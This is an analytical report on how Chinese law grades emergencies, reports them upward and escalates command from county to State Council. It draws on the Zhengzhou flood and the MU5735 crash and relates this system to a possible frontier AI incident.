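# Central and local authority to escalate emergencies in China, and how it would apply to a frontier AI incident

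## China's levels of government and the law on emergencies

China handles floods, factory explosions, epidemics and riots under one general statute, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). The Standing Committee legislates between the yearly sessions of China's parliament. An emergency (突发事件) is first the responsibility of the county where it happens, which must report it to the government above it. Responsibility can then pass up level by level until the country's top leaders direct the response. A serious incident with an advanced AI model would have to be escalated the same way, through a system that grew out of an epidemic and deals mostly with disasters, accidents and disease.

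### The ladder of governments and the Party beside it

The central government is the State Council, a cabinet under the premier. Below it are provinces, cities, counties and townships. At the end of 2024, the country had 333 divisions at the city level (officially the "prefecture" level), 2,846 at the county level and 38,712 at the township level, according to Xinhua's *Divisions of Administrative Areas in China (End of 2024)* (2026). The county level includes 977 urban districts, so where the law puts the county government in charge, that means the district government in a large city.

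Hebei, the province around Beijing, has 11 cities, 167 counties and districts, and 2,254 townships and subdistricts. News of an explosion in one of those townships ordinarily passes through a county, a city, and then the province before it reaches the State Council. Beijing and Tianjin each rank as a province and have 16 districts directly beneath them, with no city level in between.

A separate statute, the *Organic Law of Local People's Congresses and Local People's Governments* (China Daily's English version, 2022), sets out who answers to whom. Under Article 69, every local government answers to the people's congress at its own level and to the government above it, and all of them are subordinate to the State Council. They must report on major issues and ask for instructions. A higher government can also change or cancel a lower one's decisions if it finds them inappropriate. China is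 a unitary state, and its provinces, unlike American states, have no reserved powers against the center. Territorial responsibility (属地管理), the rule that the local government handles an emergency first, is therefore a division of labor that a higher level can override.

Each government has a corresponding Chinese Communist Party committee, whose secretary outranks the governor, mayor or county head. Under Article 4 of the Emergency Response Law, Party committees lead emergency work and governments take responsibility for it. The law nevertheless assigns most of its specific duties to governments. Its list of members for a local command headquarters (应急指挥机构), the body that directs a response, starts with the head of the government and does not mention the Party secretary.

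The national plan that accompanies the law describes the Party's role more explicitly. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued this National Overall Emergency Plan (the "Overall Plan") in February 2025, and Xinhua published its main text in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. Under the plan, the top leaders of the Party committee and the government jointly head the local headquarters, and both are accountable for the response. Finding out who made a decision in a Chinese emergency therefore requires looking at both offices.

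### The double line of authority

Article 83 of the organic law puts a city's health bureau under the "unified leadership" of the city government and the "operational guidance or leadership" of higher-level health authorities. Chinese officials call the vertical lines from a ministry down to its local counterparts *tiao* (条), and the territorial blocks that each local government runs *kuai* (块). Under Article 83, a higher-level department may either lead, which means it can give binding orders, or guide, which means it gives professional direction. The law for each field determines which applies.

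The local line of authority is usually the stronger one. According to the China Daily text, the local government's leaders nominate the bureau chiefs, and the same government draws up the budget. The political scientist Yang (2026) writes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that, as a result, local disease control centers before the Wuhan outbreak reported in practice to their own health commissions and governments, although China had built an online system meant to send clinicians' reports straight to the national center.

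Lawmakers have since written both lines into a single duty. Under Article 33 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (Public Health Emergency Response Law, 2025), a local health department that learns of a public health emergency must immediately tell its own government and, at the same time, the health department one level up and the national health authorities. This gives Beijing a second source of information but does not change who appoints the head of the local department.

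The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the central regulator of the internet, data and AI, has local offices that similarly work for both the CAC and their local leadership.

### From SARS to the Overall Plan

The present system dates from the SARS epidemic of 2003. Yang writes that the epidemic exposed late reporting, an opaque bureaucracy, weak research capacity and a political culture uncomfortable with rapid disclosure. Another lesson, according to Wang Longde, a vice minister of health at the time, was that controlling major epidemics concerned the whole society as well as the health authorities, and that the government should take the primary responsibility (Beijing Review, 2013).

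Over the next few years, China extended that idea from epidemics to emergencies in general. The Ministry of Health opened an emergency office in early 2004, and the country built its online disease-reporting system. In 2005 the State Council put a first overall emergency plan into effect. The Emergency Response Law, which now ranks above the plan, followed on August 30, 2007.

In 2018 the Party leadership rebuilt the emergency apparatus and created a Ministry of Emergency Management. The ministry's *文字解读《突发事件应急预案管理办法》* (2024) explains that it took over the coordination of emergency plans from the State Council's General Office. Despite the ministry's broad name, health emergencies, policing and cyber incidents stayed with other bodies.

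After the Wuhan outbreak, the Standing Committee put the Emergency Response Law on a list of 17 laws to write or revise in 2020 and 2021. It did not adopt the revised law until June 28, 2024, and the law came into force on November 1. The Overall Plan of February 2025 replaced the State Council's 2005 decision. In the latest official step, a program for 2026 to 2030, the State Council promises stronger command mechanisms and concentrates on workplace safety and natural disasters, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026).

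### Four kinds of emergency, four phases

Article 2 of the law defines an emergency as a natural disaster, accident, public health event or social safety event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious harm to society, and calls for emergency measures. The phrase "may cause" means the definition includes dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The law does not cover events outside these four kinds. Xinhua's text of the Overall Plan gives examples of each kind and names the central bodies that coordinate the response.

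| Kind | Examples in the Overall Plan | Coordinating body |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster (自然灾害) | Floods, droughts, earthquakes, forest fires | Ministry of Emergency Management |
| Accident (事故灾难) | Industrial, transport and nuclear accidents; pollution; cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents | Ministry of Emergency Management for workplace safety, Ministry of Ecology and Environment for pollution, CAC for cyber, data and information security |
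| Public health (公共卫生事件) | Epidemics, mass illness of unknown cause, mass poisoning, unsafe food or drugs | National Health Commission |
| Social safety (社会安全事件) | Crime, terrorism, mass protests, ethnic and religious incidents, financial shocks | Ministry of Public Security |

The plan introduces each set of examples with the word "mainly" (主要), so the lists are not exhaustive. Accidents are the most varied of the four kinds. They include both mine collapses and hacked databases, and different central bodies are in charge of each.

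The type of emergency determines which rules and powers apply. The law's four grades of severity and color-coded public warnings cover the first three kinds, while social safety events follow separate rules. After a disaster, an accident or an outbreak, Article 73 of the full Chinese text, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), lets the government in charge evacuate people, seal off dangerous sites, restrict movement and halt production that could make the harm worse. Article 74, on social safety events, is more about policing. It lets officers separate violent parties by force, check identity papers, close roads and control the supply of fuel, power and water in a given area. The Overall Plan recognizes that one emergency can set off another of a different kind, and it requires officials to analyze the situation and handle it as a whole when that happens.

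The law also divides emergency work into four phases, with a chapter for each. In the first, prevention and preparation, county governments must find, register and inspect sources of danger in their area, and every organization must look for hazards on its own premises. The second, monitoring and warning, includes a requirement that counties have full-time or part-time information reporters in villages, neighborhoods and relevant organizations.

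The third phase, response and rescue, begins once the event has happened. The government in charge must start its response at once, call in rescue teams and report upward, and it may set up a headquarters at the scene. In the last phase, recovery and reconstruction, the government ends the emergency measures, assesses the losses, establishes the cause and reports to the level above. After an especially major emergency (the highest grade), the Overall Plan calls for a central investigation and for its findings to be published under the relevant rules.

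The boundary between the second and third phases is less firm than the chapters suggest. The Overall Plan requires a government to start its response when an emergency has occurred or when it judges that one is about to occur. In the second case, officials may not wait for visible harm before mobilizing.

### How the laws and plans fit together

The law fixes duties and powers in general terms and leaves much of the working detail to plans. The rules for writing those plans are in the General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《突发事件应急预案管理办法》的通知* (2024). They distinguish three types of government plan:

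- An overall plan (总体应急预案) is a government's general arrangement for emergencies of every kind. The national one needs the approval of both the Party center and the State Council.
- A specialized plan (专项应急预案) deals with one type of emergency, or a few related types, where several departments have work to do. At the national level the lead department drafts it, the Ministry of Emergency Management checks that it fits with the other plans, and the State Council approves it.
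- A departmental plan (部门应急预案) covers a single department's own field. The department can adopt it at an internal meeting.

Provinces, cities and counties have the same three types of plan. They write these plans to fit national law, higher-level plans and local conditions, then file them with higher authorities or, for departmental plans, with their own government. Plans become more practical at lower levels. National plans set the grades, the levels of response and the reporting requirements. City and county plans deal with rescue, control of the scene and supplies, and village plans cover such things as who passes on a warning and where people should go. The General Office of the State Council requires every specialized and departmental plan to be drilled at least once every three years and revised whenever the risks change greatly.

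The Overall Plan leaves the conditions for starting a national response at a given level to the specialized and departmental plans for each type of emergency, which makes those plans more important than their modest rank suggests. If a new type of emergency has no such plan, the general chain of command still applies, but without thresholds specific to that type.

Under the last paragraph of Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law, any rules on public health emergencies in the infectious diseases law or related laws take precedence, and the Emergency Response Law applies where those laws have no rule. The Public Health Emergency Response Law added a layer in 2025. In an epidemic, officials now look first for a specific rule in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国传染病防治法* (2025), the revised infectious diseases law, which also covers sudden outbreaks of unknown cause.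 If it has none, they turn to the Public Health Emergency Response Law, and then to the Emergency Response Law.

Article 2 gives this priority only to laws on public health. Under a broader exception in Article 17, if a law or administrative regulation makes a State Council department responsible for managing an emergency, that department takes charge and local governments assist it.

If the measures in the ordinary laws are not enough to handle an especially major emergency, Article 103 lets the Standing Committee or the State Council declare a state of emergency (紧急状态) under the constitution. A state of emergency is exceptional, and most of the fairly common events that Chinese law calls "emergencies" never come close to one.

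Within the ordinary system, three decisions determine how far and how fast an emergency escalates: reporting it upward, taking command of the response, and warning the public. Different people can hold these powers, and a government may exercise one well and another badly. A county can, for example, report promptly to the city without warning its own residents. The National People's Congress Standing Committee treated the three as separate duties in Article 95, where the grounds for disciplining officials include late, false or concealed reports, failure to issue a timely warning, and refusal to obey a higher government's command.

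## How the severity of an incident is graded

The Emergency Response Law contains three scales, each with four steps. The incident grade measures how severe an event is, the warning level measures how dangerous an expected event looks, and the response level measures how far a government mobilizes. *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (Gong, 2025) instead describes the "four-tiered emergency system" of Chinese official media as one framework.

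| | Incident grade (Article 3) | Warning level (Article 63) | Response level (Article 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Especially major, major, significant, ordinary | Red, orange, yellow, blue | Level I to Level IV |
| What it measures | Harm to society, extent of the effects | Urgency, how the event is developing, harm it could cause | Nature of the event, harm it could cause, extent of the effects |
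| Who sets the thresholds | The State Council or a department it names | The State Council or a department it names | The State Council or a department it names; governments and departments then fix the levels in their own plans |
| What it triggers | How far up reports go, which government commands, who investigates | Precautions before the event | Mobilization of departments, rescue teams and supplies |

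Warning levels exist only for disasters, accidents and health events that officials can anticipate. Under Article 66 of the law, after a blue or yellow warning the local government must activate its emergency plan, step up monitoring, have experts assess the danger and keep the public informed. After an orange or red warning, it must also take at least one of the stronger measures listed in Article 67, which include putting rescue teams on standby, evacuating people and closing dangerous places.

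Each government sets a response level for its own effort. Under Article 72, the government that starts a response must state what it is responding to, the level, the expected duration and the measures. Because each government writes its own plan, a city can be at Level I for a flood while the national response to it is at a lower level or has not begun.

Some of the confusion comes from the labels. The grading standard for environmental incidents, *突发环境事件分级标准*, labels its highest incident grade with the Roman numeral I, which governments also use for their highest response. An older emergency plan from Wujin, a district of the city of Changzhou, puts Level I, "especially major" and red together in a single line (Wujin District's *常州市武进区突发公共事件总体应急预案*, 2008). The current law does not tie a step on one scale to the same step on another.

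When a flood hit Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, on July 20, 2021, the city's emergency response level lagged behind the weather service's warning level. State Council investigators gave the timeline in an interview, Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022). The weather service issued its fifth red warning at 16:01, and the city started its Level I response at 16:30. In the four hill towns west of the city, 251 people died or went missing, more than 90 percent of them between 13:00 and 15:00, before the Level I response began. The city had not ordered gatherings canceled or schools and businesses closed after the red warnings. The investigators blamed a weak link between warning and response, and recommended numerical standards for both.

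### Thresholds for accidents and disasters

The clearest numerical thresholds are for workplace accidents, in a 2007 State Council regulation, *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*. An accident needs to reach only one of a grade's three thresholds to enter that grade.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |
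| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million |
| Significant | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million |
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million |

Serious injuries include acute industrial poisoning. The grade determines who investigates: the county for an ordinary accident, the city for a significant one, the province for a major one, and the State Council or a department it authorizes for an especially major one. The grade also affects the penalty. Under the regulation as issued in 2007, a responsible company faced a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for an ordinary accident and 2 million to 5 million yuan for an especially major one. Article 44 also allows the State Council or a local government to order an investigation of an accident that hurt nobody but had a very bad effect on society.

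Other standards rely less on casualties. Under the environmental standard, pollution counts as especially major if it forces 50,000 people to leave their homes or cuts off a city's central drinking-water intake, even if nobody dies.

The death toll that makes a natural disaster "especially major" depends on the hazard. Wujin's plan reprints the thresholds that Jiangsu province adapted from the national trial standards of the time. A storm or a landslide was especially major at 30 deaths. An earthquake needed 300 deaths and losses above 1 percent of the province's yearly output, or a magnitude of at least 7.0 in a densely populated area. The magnitude rule is useful because seismologists can measure an earthquake long before anyone can count its victims. Jiangsu also graded the threat of a landslide as especially major if it meant moving 1,000 people.

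Disaster relief has a separate set of triggers, and these start a response instead of assigning a grade. The State Council issued a revised national relief plan in February 2024, with four levels of national response that depend on the severity of the disaster and the need for relief. It covers national relief work in major and especially major disasters. Local governments start their own relief plans, with thresholds to match their size. In Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, any one of the following is enough for Level I, according to the Baotou city government's table of triggers:

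- 20 deaths
- 100,000 people who need emergency shelter or aid
- 10,000 rooms, or 3,000 households' homes, collapsed or badly damaged
- a drought that leaves at least a quarter of the farming and herding population in hardship

Level IV, the lowest, starts at 3 deaths, 10,000 people in need or 300 damaged rooms. Baotou's leaders can also start a response in other circumstances they judge serious enough.

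Twenty deaths in a storm would therefore justify Baotou's highest response, although Jiangsu's old standard would have graded the same storm only "major", the second grade. A response can also skip levels. CGTN's *Top-level emergency response activated for disaster relief in NW China* (2024) reported that Shaanxi province raised its relief response from Level IV straight to Level I in July 2024, after rain-triggered disasters had killed at least 20 people.

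These numbers may soon change. The central government has begun a new round of revisions to national emergency plans, according to a 2026 notice from the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau, and cities are to adjust their own plans as the national ones change.

### Separate rules for social safety incidents

The four statutory grades have excluded social safety events since the 2007 version of the law. The central authorities do not appear to have published the separate rules the Overall Plan refers to, so outsiders cannot tell with confidence what now makes a protest or an attack "especially major".

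The older trial standards give some idea of what such rules contain. In the Jiangsu version in Wujin's plan, a mass incident was especially major if at least 5,000 people took part and it seriously affected social stability, and major if 1,000 to 4,999 people took part and it had a fairly large impact. Ten deaths were also enough for the top grade, a lower threshold than for accidents. Several triggers had no numerical threshold. An assault on the offices of a county's Party committee or government counted as especially major, and so did an unapproved student march off campus that set off a chain reaction elsewhere.

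These standards date from the 2000s, and the present rules may differ greatly. The standards still suggest that officials grade social safety incidents partly by political threat, which officials can judge on the first day but an outsider would find hard to check.

### When the toll rises and the event does not change

Suppose water floods a coal mine one morning and kills all 31 miners underground within the hour, but nobody on the surface knows they are dead. Rescuers bring up the bodies over two days. Nobody else is hurt, and early estimates put the direct loss below 10 million yuan. Applying the 2007 regulation to the confirmed deaths gives the following result.

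| Time | Confirmed dead | Missing | Grade | Who would investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, noon | 2 | 29 | Ordinary | County |
| Day 1, midnight | 9 | 22 | Significant | City |
| Day 2, noon | 17 | 14 | Major | Province |
| Day 2, evening | 31 | 0 | Especially major | State Council or a department it authorizes |

The accident was just as severe at noon on the first day, when it was formally a matter for the county. Under Article 10 of the regulation, safety officials report an ordinary accident only as far up as the city, but they must report a major one to Beijing. A low initial count therefore affects who is told about the accident as well as how it is graded.

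The regulation partly allows for this. Article 12 requires the first report to include missing people and possible further casualties, which would alert a careful reader to the 29 other miners. Officials must also report changes in the toll for 30 days, or for 7 days after a fire or road accident. If the new toll moves the accident into a higher grade within that period, a higher-level government can open its own investigation. This corrects the record and the choice of investigator, but too late to help with the rescue.

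A different definition would remove most of the lag in this example. A standard for accidents in transport construction, which the Meizhou city government has published, counts missing people as dead and also grades by the number of lives in danger. Under those rules, the same 31 people would make an accident especially major from the first hour. However, some events would get a high grade even though everyone was later rescued alive.

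Under the Overall Plan, officials assign command based on a first judgment of the grade, without waiting for a final count. They must immediately report any event that could become major or especially major, even if it does not meet the thresholds. Governments should also raise the response level decisively for improbable, high-risk events outside normal experience. These rules depend on someone being willing to predict a disaster before it shows in the figures. That is even harder with a new kind of hazard, such as a failure of an advanced AI model, because officials have no measure comparable to an earthquake's magnitude.

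In a real disaster the lag can last far longer than two days. On July 21, 2021, the day after the worst of the rain in Zhengzhou, the known toll was 25 dead and 7 missing, according to Deutsche Welle's *豪雨之後鄭州出現嚴重內澇* (2021). By July 27 the toll for the whole province was 63 dead, and Zhengzhou had already lowered its response from Level I to Level III, according to *China* (2021) from DG ECHO, the European Commission's humanitarian aid department. The toll then rose from 99 to 302 in three days, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood*, and the final figure was 398 dead and missing. Lowering the response while the count was still rising may have been reasonable, because the response level depends on the work left to do and the water was receding. The delayed count probably made little difference to the grade either, because Henan's losses came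 to 120 billion yuan, about 2,400 times the 50 million yuan at which Jiangsu's standard put a storm in the top grade. An event that kills many people but destroys little property could not get a high grade from its losses while the deaths were still being counted.

### Who does the counting

Some of the lag in Zhengzhou was deliberate. The investigators told Zhengzhou Daily that officials had concealed 139 deaths and disappearances at various stages: 75 at the city level, 49 at the county level and 15 in townships and subdistricts. The State Council's English account of the inquiry adds that the authorities did not tally and report casualties daily, although the rules required it. The city government, whose own preparations for the storm were in question, hid more than half of the concealed cases.

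Counties also provide the first figures for workplace accidents. Since January 2016, their safety departments have entered accidents directly into a national online system, under a 2015 notice from the State Council's Work Safety Committee office. The office introduced the system because the old method, in which each level compiled figures for the next, was slow and inaccurate. Direct entry gives officials at the intermediate levels fewer chances to alter the figures, but the system still depends on what the county enters.

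County leaders have reasons to want that number low. State Council Order 302 of 2001 makes the heads of local governments liable to discipline, and in some cases prosecution, if they neglect their duties in connection with the most serious class of accidents. The grades are also a measure of national performance. In January 2026 the Ministry of Emergency Management reported that China had had no especially major workplace accidents in 2025 and fewer than ten in the top two grades combined, according to Huanqiu's *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数 今年将深化重点行业领域全链条专项整治* (2026). With totals that small, a single death that raises an accident's toll from nine to ten noticeably changes the national figures. The people closest to the facts therefore have the most to lose from an accurate count, though this does not prove that any official has understated a toll to stay under a threshold.

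Officials can also change how a death is classified. During the Zhengzhou flood, water ran into an aluminum plant in Dengfeng and reacted with molten metal. The explosion killed five people, which is within the range for a significant workplace accident. According to the investigators, the local township's Party committee and government did not report the true cause of the deaths and improperly used disaster reconstruction money to compensate the families.

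Under the 2007 regulation, a company that hides an accident faces a fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan, at least five times the maximum for causing an ordinary accident. Officials who hide accidents face discipline or prosecution. These penalties deter people only if someone above them is likely to discover the real toll. In Zhengzhou, discovering it took a State Council inquiry with more than 450 interviews, and the government published the results six months after the flood.

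## Which level of government takes command

The grade of an incident largely determines which government directs the response, but nobody has to wait for a grade before acting. Articles 16 to 20 of the Emergency Response Law give county governments first responsibility for every emergency, whatever its severity, and set out how command moves up from there.

### From the county upward

Article 16 establishes a general system of unified command, with responsibility divided by type and grade and territorial responsibility as the main rule. Under Article 17, the county where the emergency happens must immediately contain it, organize the rescue and report upward. If the county cannot eliminate the serious harm or bring it under effective control, it must promptly inform a higher government, which must then act and take over leadership of the response.

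Article 17 does not specify which higher government takes over from a county. The county's ordinary report goes to the government "one level up" (上一级), but the handover is to a "higher-level" government (上级), which could be the city, the province or the State Council. The article also does not specify who judges that the county has lost control. The county knows the situation best, but its leaders may be reluctant to admit failure. A higher government does not have to wait for them to admit it, because the organic law lets it override a lower one at any time.

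According to Yang, Xi Jinping called in February 2020 for a centralized, unified command system for major epidemics that would work smoothly across ministries and territories. Wong reported in *China reinforces central emergency response law as vast swathes battle downpours, drought* that the 2024 revision of the law strengthened central leadership. County governments nevertheless remained the first to act.

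Under Article 18, when an emergency crosses a boundary, the government one level above all the affected areas is responsible. If they have no such government in common, the governments one level above each area are jointly responsible. For example, if a river carries a chemical spill from one county into another in the same city, the city government takes charge. If the second county belongs to a different city, the two city governments share responsibility. If the affected areas are provinces, their only common superior is the State Council.

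The rule is awkward for Beijing, whose districts have no city level above them. If the spill ran from a Beijing district into a county in Hebei, Article 18, read literally, would make Beijing, which ranks as a province, share command with an ordinary Hebei city. The Overall Plan is looser and also allows the affected areas to respond jointly without passing command upward.

Article 19 gives every government at county level and above a command headquarters. Its members include the head of the government, department heads, and leaders of the fire and rescue service and of the locally stationed army and armed police. Under Article 24, troops take part in accordance with military regulations and the orders of the State Council and the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. The army's membership in the headquarters therefore does not put it under the local government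 head's orders. Paltemaa (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, likewise describes army representatives in local headquarters as keeping their own chain of command.

Under Article 20, a headquarters' orders have the same force as those of the government that created it, and that government is legally liable for them. Article 25 adds a modest check by requiring the government to file the orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at its own level, and to report to that committee when the emergency is over.

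### Command by grade, and the premier's role

Under the Overall Plan, command depends on the grade that officials give an event in their initial assessment. In principle, the province's Party committee and government command the response to an especially major or major event. City leaders do so for a significant event, and county leaders for an ordinary one. If the government in charge cannot handle the event, the next level up either supports it or coordinates the response itself.

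That first judgment can determine which level of government takes command. In the flooded coal mine from the previous section, rescuers had confirmed two deaths by noon on the first day, and 29 miners were missing. Officials who counted only the confirmed deaths would leave the county in command, while those who judged that all 31 men had probably died would call in the province, two levels up, a day and a half before the last body reached the surface.

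Article 19 seems to contradict the plan on especially major emergencies, the highest level. Under that article, the State Council, led by the premier, studies, decides on and arranges the response, which raises the question of whether the premier or the provincial leadership is in charge.

The two rules are compatible if deciding and commanding are separate jobs. Neither document defines the difference, but the Overall Plan uses a different term for each. The Party center and the State Council "make decisions and arrangements" (决策部署) for an especially major event, while the province "organizes and commands" (组织指挥) the response. After a severe earthquake, for example, central leaders might decide whether to send more troops, release national reserves or create a national headquarters. The province would choose which villages to evacuate first, where to send the rescue teams and which roads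 to close.

Gong, explaining the plan for China's state broadcaster, similarly says that the province leads the response to emergencies in the top two grades and that the central government steps in to direct the most serious events. Paltemaa describes a more centralized practice, in which the State Council leads the response to every especially major emergency, usually through the premier. He wrote before the plan came out and relied on the 2007 version of the law.

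The accounts differ less than they seem to, because the plan lets the central government take command whenever "necessary" (必要时) without defining what counts as necessary. A province therefore commands the response to an especially major emergency only as long as the central government leaves it in charge.

### How the center steps in

Beijing can become involved without taking command, and the form it chooses affects how much authority the province keeps.

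| Central step | Basis | Who commands |
|---|---|---|
| Central leaders decide the overall response | Article 19 of the law; Overall Plan | The province, in principle |
| Beijing sends a work team or sets up a forward headquarters | Article 19 (work teams); Overall Plan (both) | The province, with central guidance |
| Beijing uses or creates a national command headquarters | Article 19; Overall Plan | The national headquarters |
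| A law or administrative regulation puts a central department in charge | Article 17 | The department, with local support |

A work team (工作组) is responsible for "guiding" the response. In Paltemaa's view, such teams help local officials get resources from higher levels and keep the central government informed of the real situation. The province formally remains in command, but a governor is unlikely to ignore guidance from a vice premier who is there in person.

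A national command headquarters goes further by directing and coordinating the whole response. Beijing can use an existing headquarters for that type of emergency or, with the approval of the Party center and the State Council, create a new one. Its members come from central Party, government and military departments as well as the local leadership. It brings in officials, medical experts and rescue teams from elsewhere, and it decides on requests from local leaders. The most important matters still go to the Party center and the State Council.

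One of the national headquarters' duties under the plan is to manage relations between local leaders and "central units" (中央单位) in the area. These bodies answer to the central government, and a governor cannot simply give them orders. This may be a reason to create a national headquarters even when the province has enough rescuers.

The exception for central departments in Article 17 requires a law or an administrative regulation. Only the State Council issues administrative regulations, so a ministry apparently cannot give itself command by writing a departmental plan. The Overall Plan gives several ministries, and the CAC for cyber incidents, a coordinating role that is weaker than command. They organize and guide work in their own fields, and they do the coordinating work for the national headquarters if there is one.

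Under the 2013 revision of the national nuclear emergency plan, the plant's operator is responsible for the response on the site and the province for the response outside it, so even a nuclear accident does not automatically put the central government in command. A national committee, chaired by the minister of industry and information technology, coordinates the work. If necessary, the central government sets up a national headquarters under a State Council leader.

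It is unclear whether the Overall Plan's instruction to raise the response decisively for improbable, high-risk events changes who is in command. The phrase 提级响应 ("respond at a raised level") could mean that a higher level of government should take over. It more likely means that the government already in charge should mobilize further, because the sentence just before it is about adjusting response levels. On that reading, a city could go to Level I for a strange new hazard and remain in command. It would hand over command only if the first judgment put the event in a higher grade, if the event exceeded the city's capacity, or if a higher government stepped in.

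The plan does not define what counts as an improbable or high-risk event. Officials can therefore act early without meeting a numerical threshold, but an official who hesitates can argue that the instruction did not apply.

### The Party leadership

Article 4 of the law places all emergency work under the Party's leadership, but the law sets out no procedure for exercising that leadership. Article 19 mentions the State Council and the premier but not the Party. The Overall Plan names the Party center before the State Council and requires both to approve a new national headquarters.

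Paltemaa told the commission that Party leaders determine the level of an emergency and that this is essentially a political decision. Behind the State Council's headquarters, he said, there is always a more authoritative Party body, a temporary "leading small group" (领导小组) made up of the Party secretaries of the organizations involved. The headquarters derives its authority from the Party. It is hard for an outsider to verify that such a group always exists, but Xi did lead the Covid-19 response through a central group of this kind.

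Wang and Chen (2021) conclude in *People's Republic of China*, a survey of the country's legal response to Covid-19, that merging Party and state made joint command easier and left little room for disputes between authorities. They also found that Party bodies made or approved most of the decisions, although their status in Chinese law was ambiguous. The joint Party and government command centers that directed much of the local response likewise had "little status in law".

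Article 20 of the 2024 law closes part of this gap by making clear which government is liable when an order from a headquarters harms someone. It is harder to hold a Party committee accountable for telling the headquarters what to order because, as Wang and Chen point out, no state body supervises the Party. Party leaders are accountable mainly to the Party itself, although the Overall Plan provides for punishment under both state law and the Party's internal rules.

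### A handover in practice: the 2022 plane crash in Guangxi

On March 21, 2022, China Eastern flight MU5735 crashed into a mountainside in Teng county, part of the city of Wuzhou in Guangxi, a southern region that ranks as a province. China Daily's *What we know so far about MU5735 crash* (2022) reports that all 132 people on board died and gives the time of the crash as 14:21, though the first reports said 14:38. The 2007 version of the law and the 2005 overall plan were then in force, so the response took place under an earlier form of the same system.

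Local and regional emergency services responded first. Wuzhou's fire service sent 23 vehicles and 117 people, and at around 15:00 Guangxi's fire authorities ordered reinforcements from the regional capital, Nanning, according to the next day's newspaper in Nanhai, a district in neighboring Guangdong. Hong Kong Free Press' *China Eastern plane carrying 133 crashes in rural China, casualties unknown* (2022) noted that state television cited the provincial emergency bureau in reporting a fire on the mountain. The national aviation regulator activated its emergency procedures and sent a work team.

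The country's top leaders became involved the same day. Huanqiu reported that Xi "immediately" ordered an all-out search and told the State Council to send senior officials to coordinate at the site. Premier Li Keqiang also issued written instructions. On March 22, Vice Premier Liu He and State Councilor Wang Yong visited the crash site and heard a progress report, according to CGTN's *Senior Chinese officials guide plane crash rescue, probe in S China* (2022).

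The *Global Times* (萧, 陶 and colleagues) reported that a national emergency headquarters was holding a press conference in Wuzhou by nine o'clock that evening, about 30 hours after the crash. Officials from the aviation regulator, the airline and the Guangxi rescue effort spoke. At the headquarters' fourth press conference two days later, the regulator's head of aviation safety discussed the wreckage and the search for the second flight recorder, according to a Zhengzhou newspaper.

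These events fit the distinction between deciding and commanding fairly well. Rescuers from the city and the region started work without waiting for Beijing, Xi and Li gave general instructions within hours, and a national headquarters was in place by the following evening at the latest. The regulator contributed the expertise, as a lead department would under the current plan. It is harder to tell who commanded during the first night, or whether Guangxi asked the center to take over. But Xi's order did not depend on such a request, and he gave it while the casualties were still unknown. The number of people on board already showed how serious the crash was.

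The crash was an easy test in some respects. The regulator in Beijing learned of it almost at once, nobody could have hidden it, and the damage was complete within minutes. The center has much less reason to step in on the first day when a danger starts small and only local officials can see it.

### The state of emergency

Central authorities took command in Guangxi under the ordinary rules, without declaring a state of emergency. Declaring one is the last resort under Article 103 and has more to do with legal powers than with command.

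The power to declare a state of emergency dates from a March 2004 constitutional amendment that replaced "martial law" with "state of emergency", according to the text published by the USC US-China Institute. Governors and mayors do not have this power. NPC Observer's *“State of Emergency” and Enforcement of China’s “Zero-Covid” Policy* (2022) reports that the National People's Congress Standing Committee can declare a state of emergency for the whole country or for one or more provinces, while the State Council can declare one only for part of a province.

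NPC Observer wrote in August 2022 that neither body had ever done so, and neither appears to have done so since. Even Covid-19 did not lead to a declaration. Thirty-one provincial-level governments had started their Level I responses by January 30, 2020, and officials locked down Wuhan and then much of Hubei under ordinary powers and local orders. Wang and Chen find this choice puzzling. They argue that without a declaration, the constitution and the laws protecting basic rights should in theory have continued to apply as normal, which casts doubt on the legality of many lockdown measures.

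Article 50 of the law on public security penalties, as it stood in 2022, let police fine or detain people who disobeyed government orders issued in a "state of emergency". The law professor Tong Zhiwei and many other scholars took this to mean a constitutional state of emergency, which would bar police from using the article against people who broke Covid-19 rules. NPC Observer found that the legislative history supported this narrow reading, but police and most courts had long read the phrase more broadly. A study of almost 1,900 police decisions from 2013 to early 2020 found that police had applied the article during typhoon warnings, heavy smog and an outbreak of swine fever. In a 2019 case, a court in Sichuan upheld ten days' detention for a woman who had burned mulberry branches at the edge of a forest during a local fire ban.

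The Emergency Response Law began as a "State of Emergency" law, which government departments drafted after SARS, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *NPCSC To Examine a Draft Emergency Response Law in June* (2006). The draft had been renamed by June 2006, when the Standing Committee was due to examine it, and the committee passed it the following year as a general statute on emergencies. Yu An, a professor at Tsinghua University, argued in Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2020) that China still needed a separate state of emergency law to give the government a proper basis for its powers and to protect citizens' rights.

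Article 103 of the 2024 revision leaves the rules for any extraordinary measures to "relevant laws" or separate rules from the Standing Committee. If Beijing declares a state of emergency, the Standing Committee may have to write some of those rules during the crisis.

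## How local officials must report upward, and why they may not

A government can take command of an emergency only if it knows about it. The aviation regulator in Beijing learned of the Guangxi crash almost at once, but news of most emergencies reaches the central government through a chain of local officials, each of whom may have a reason to delay it.

### From the scene to the State Council

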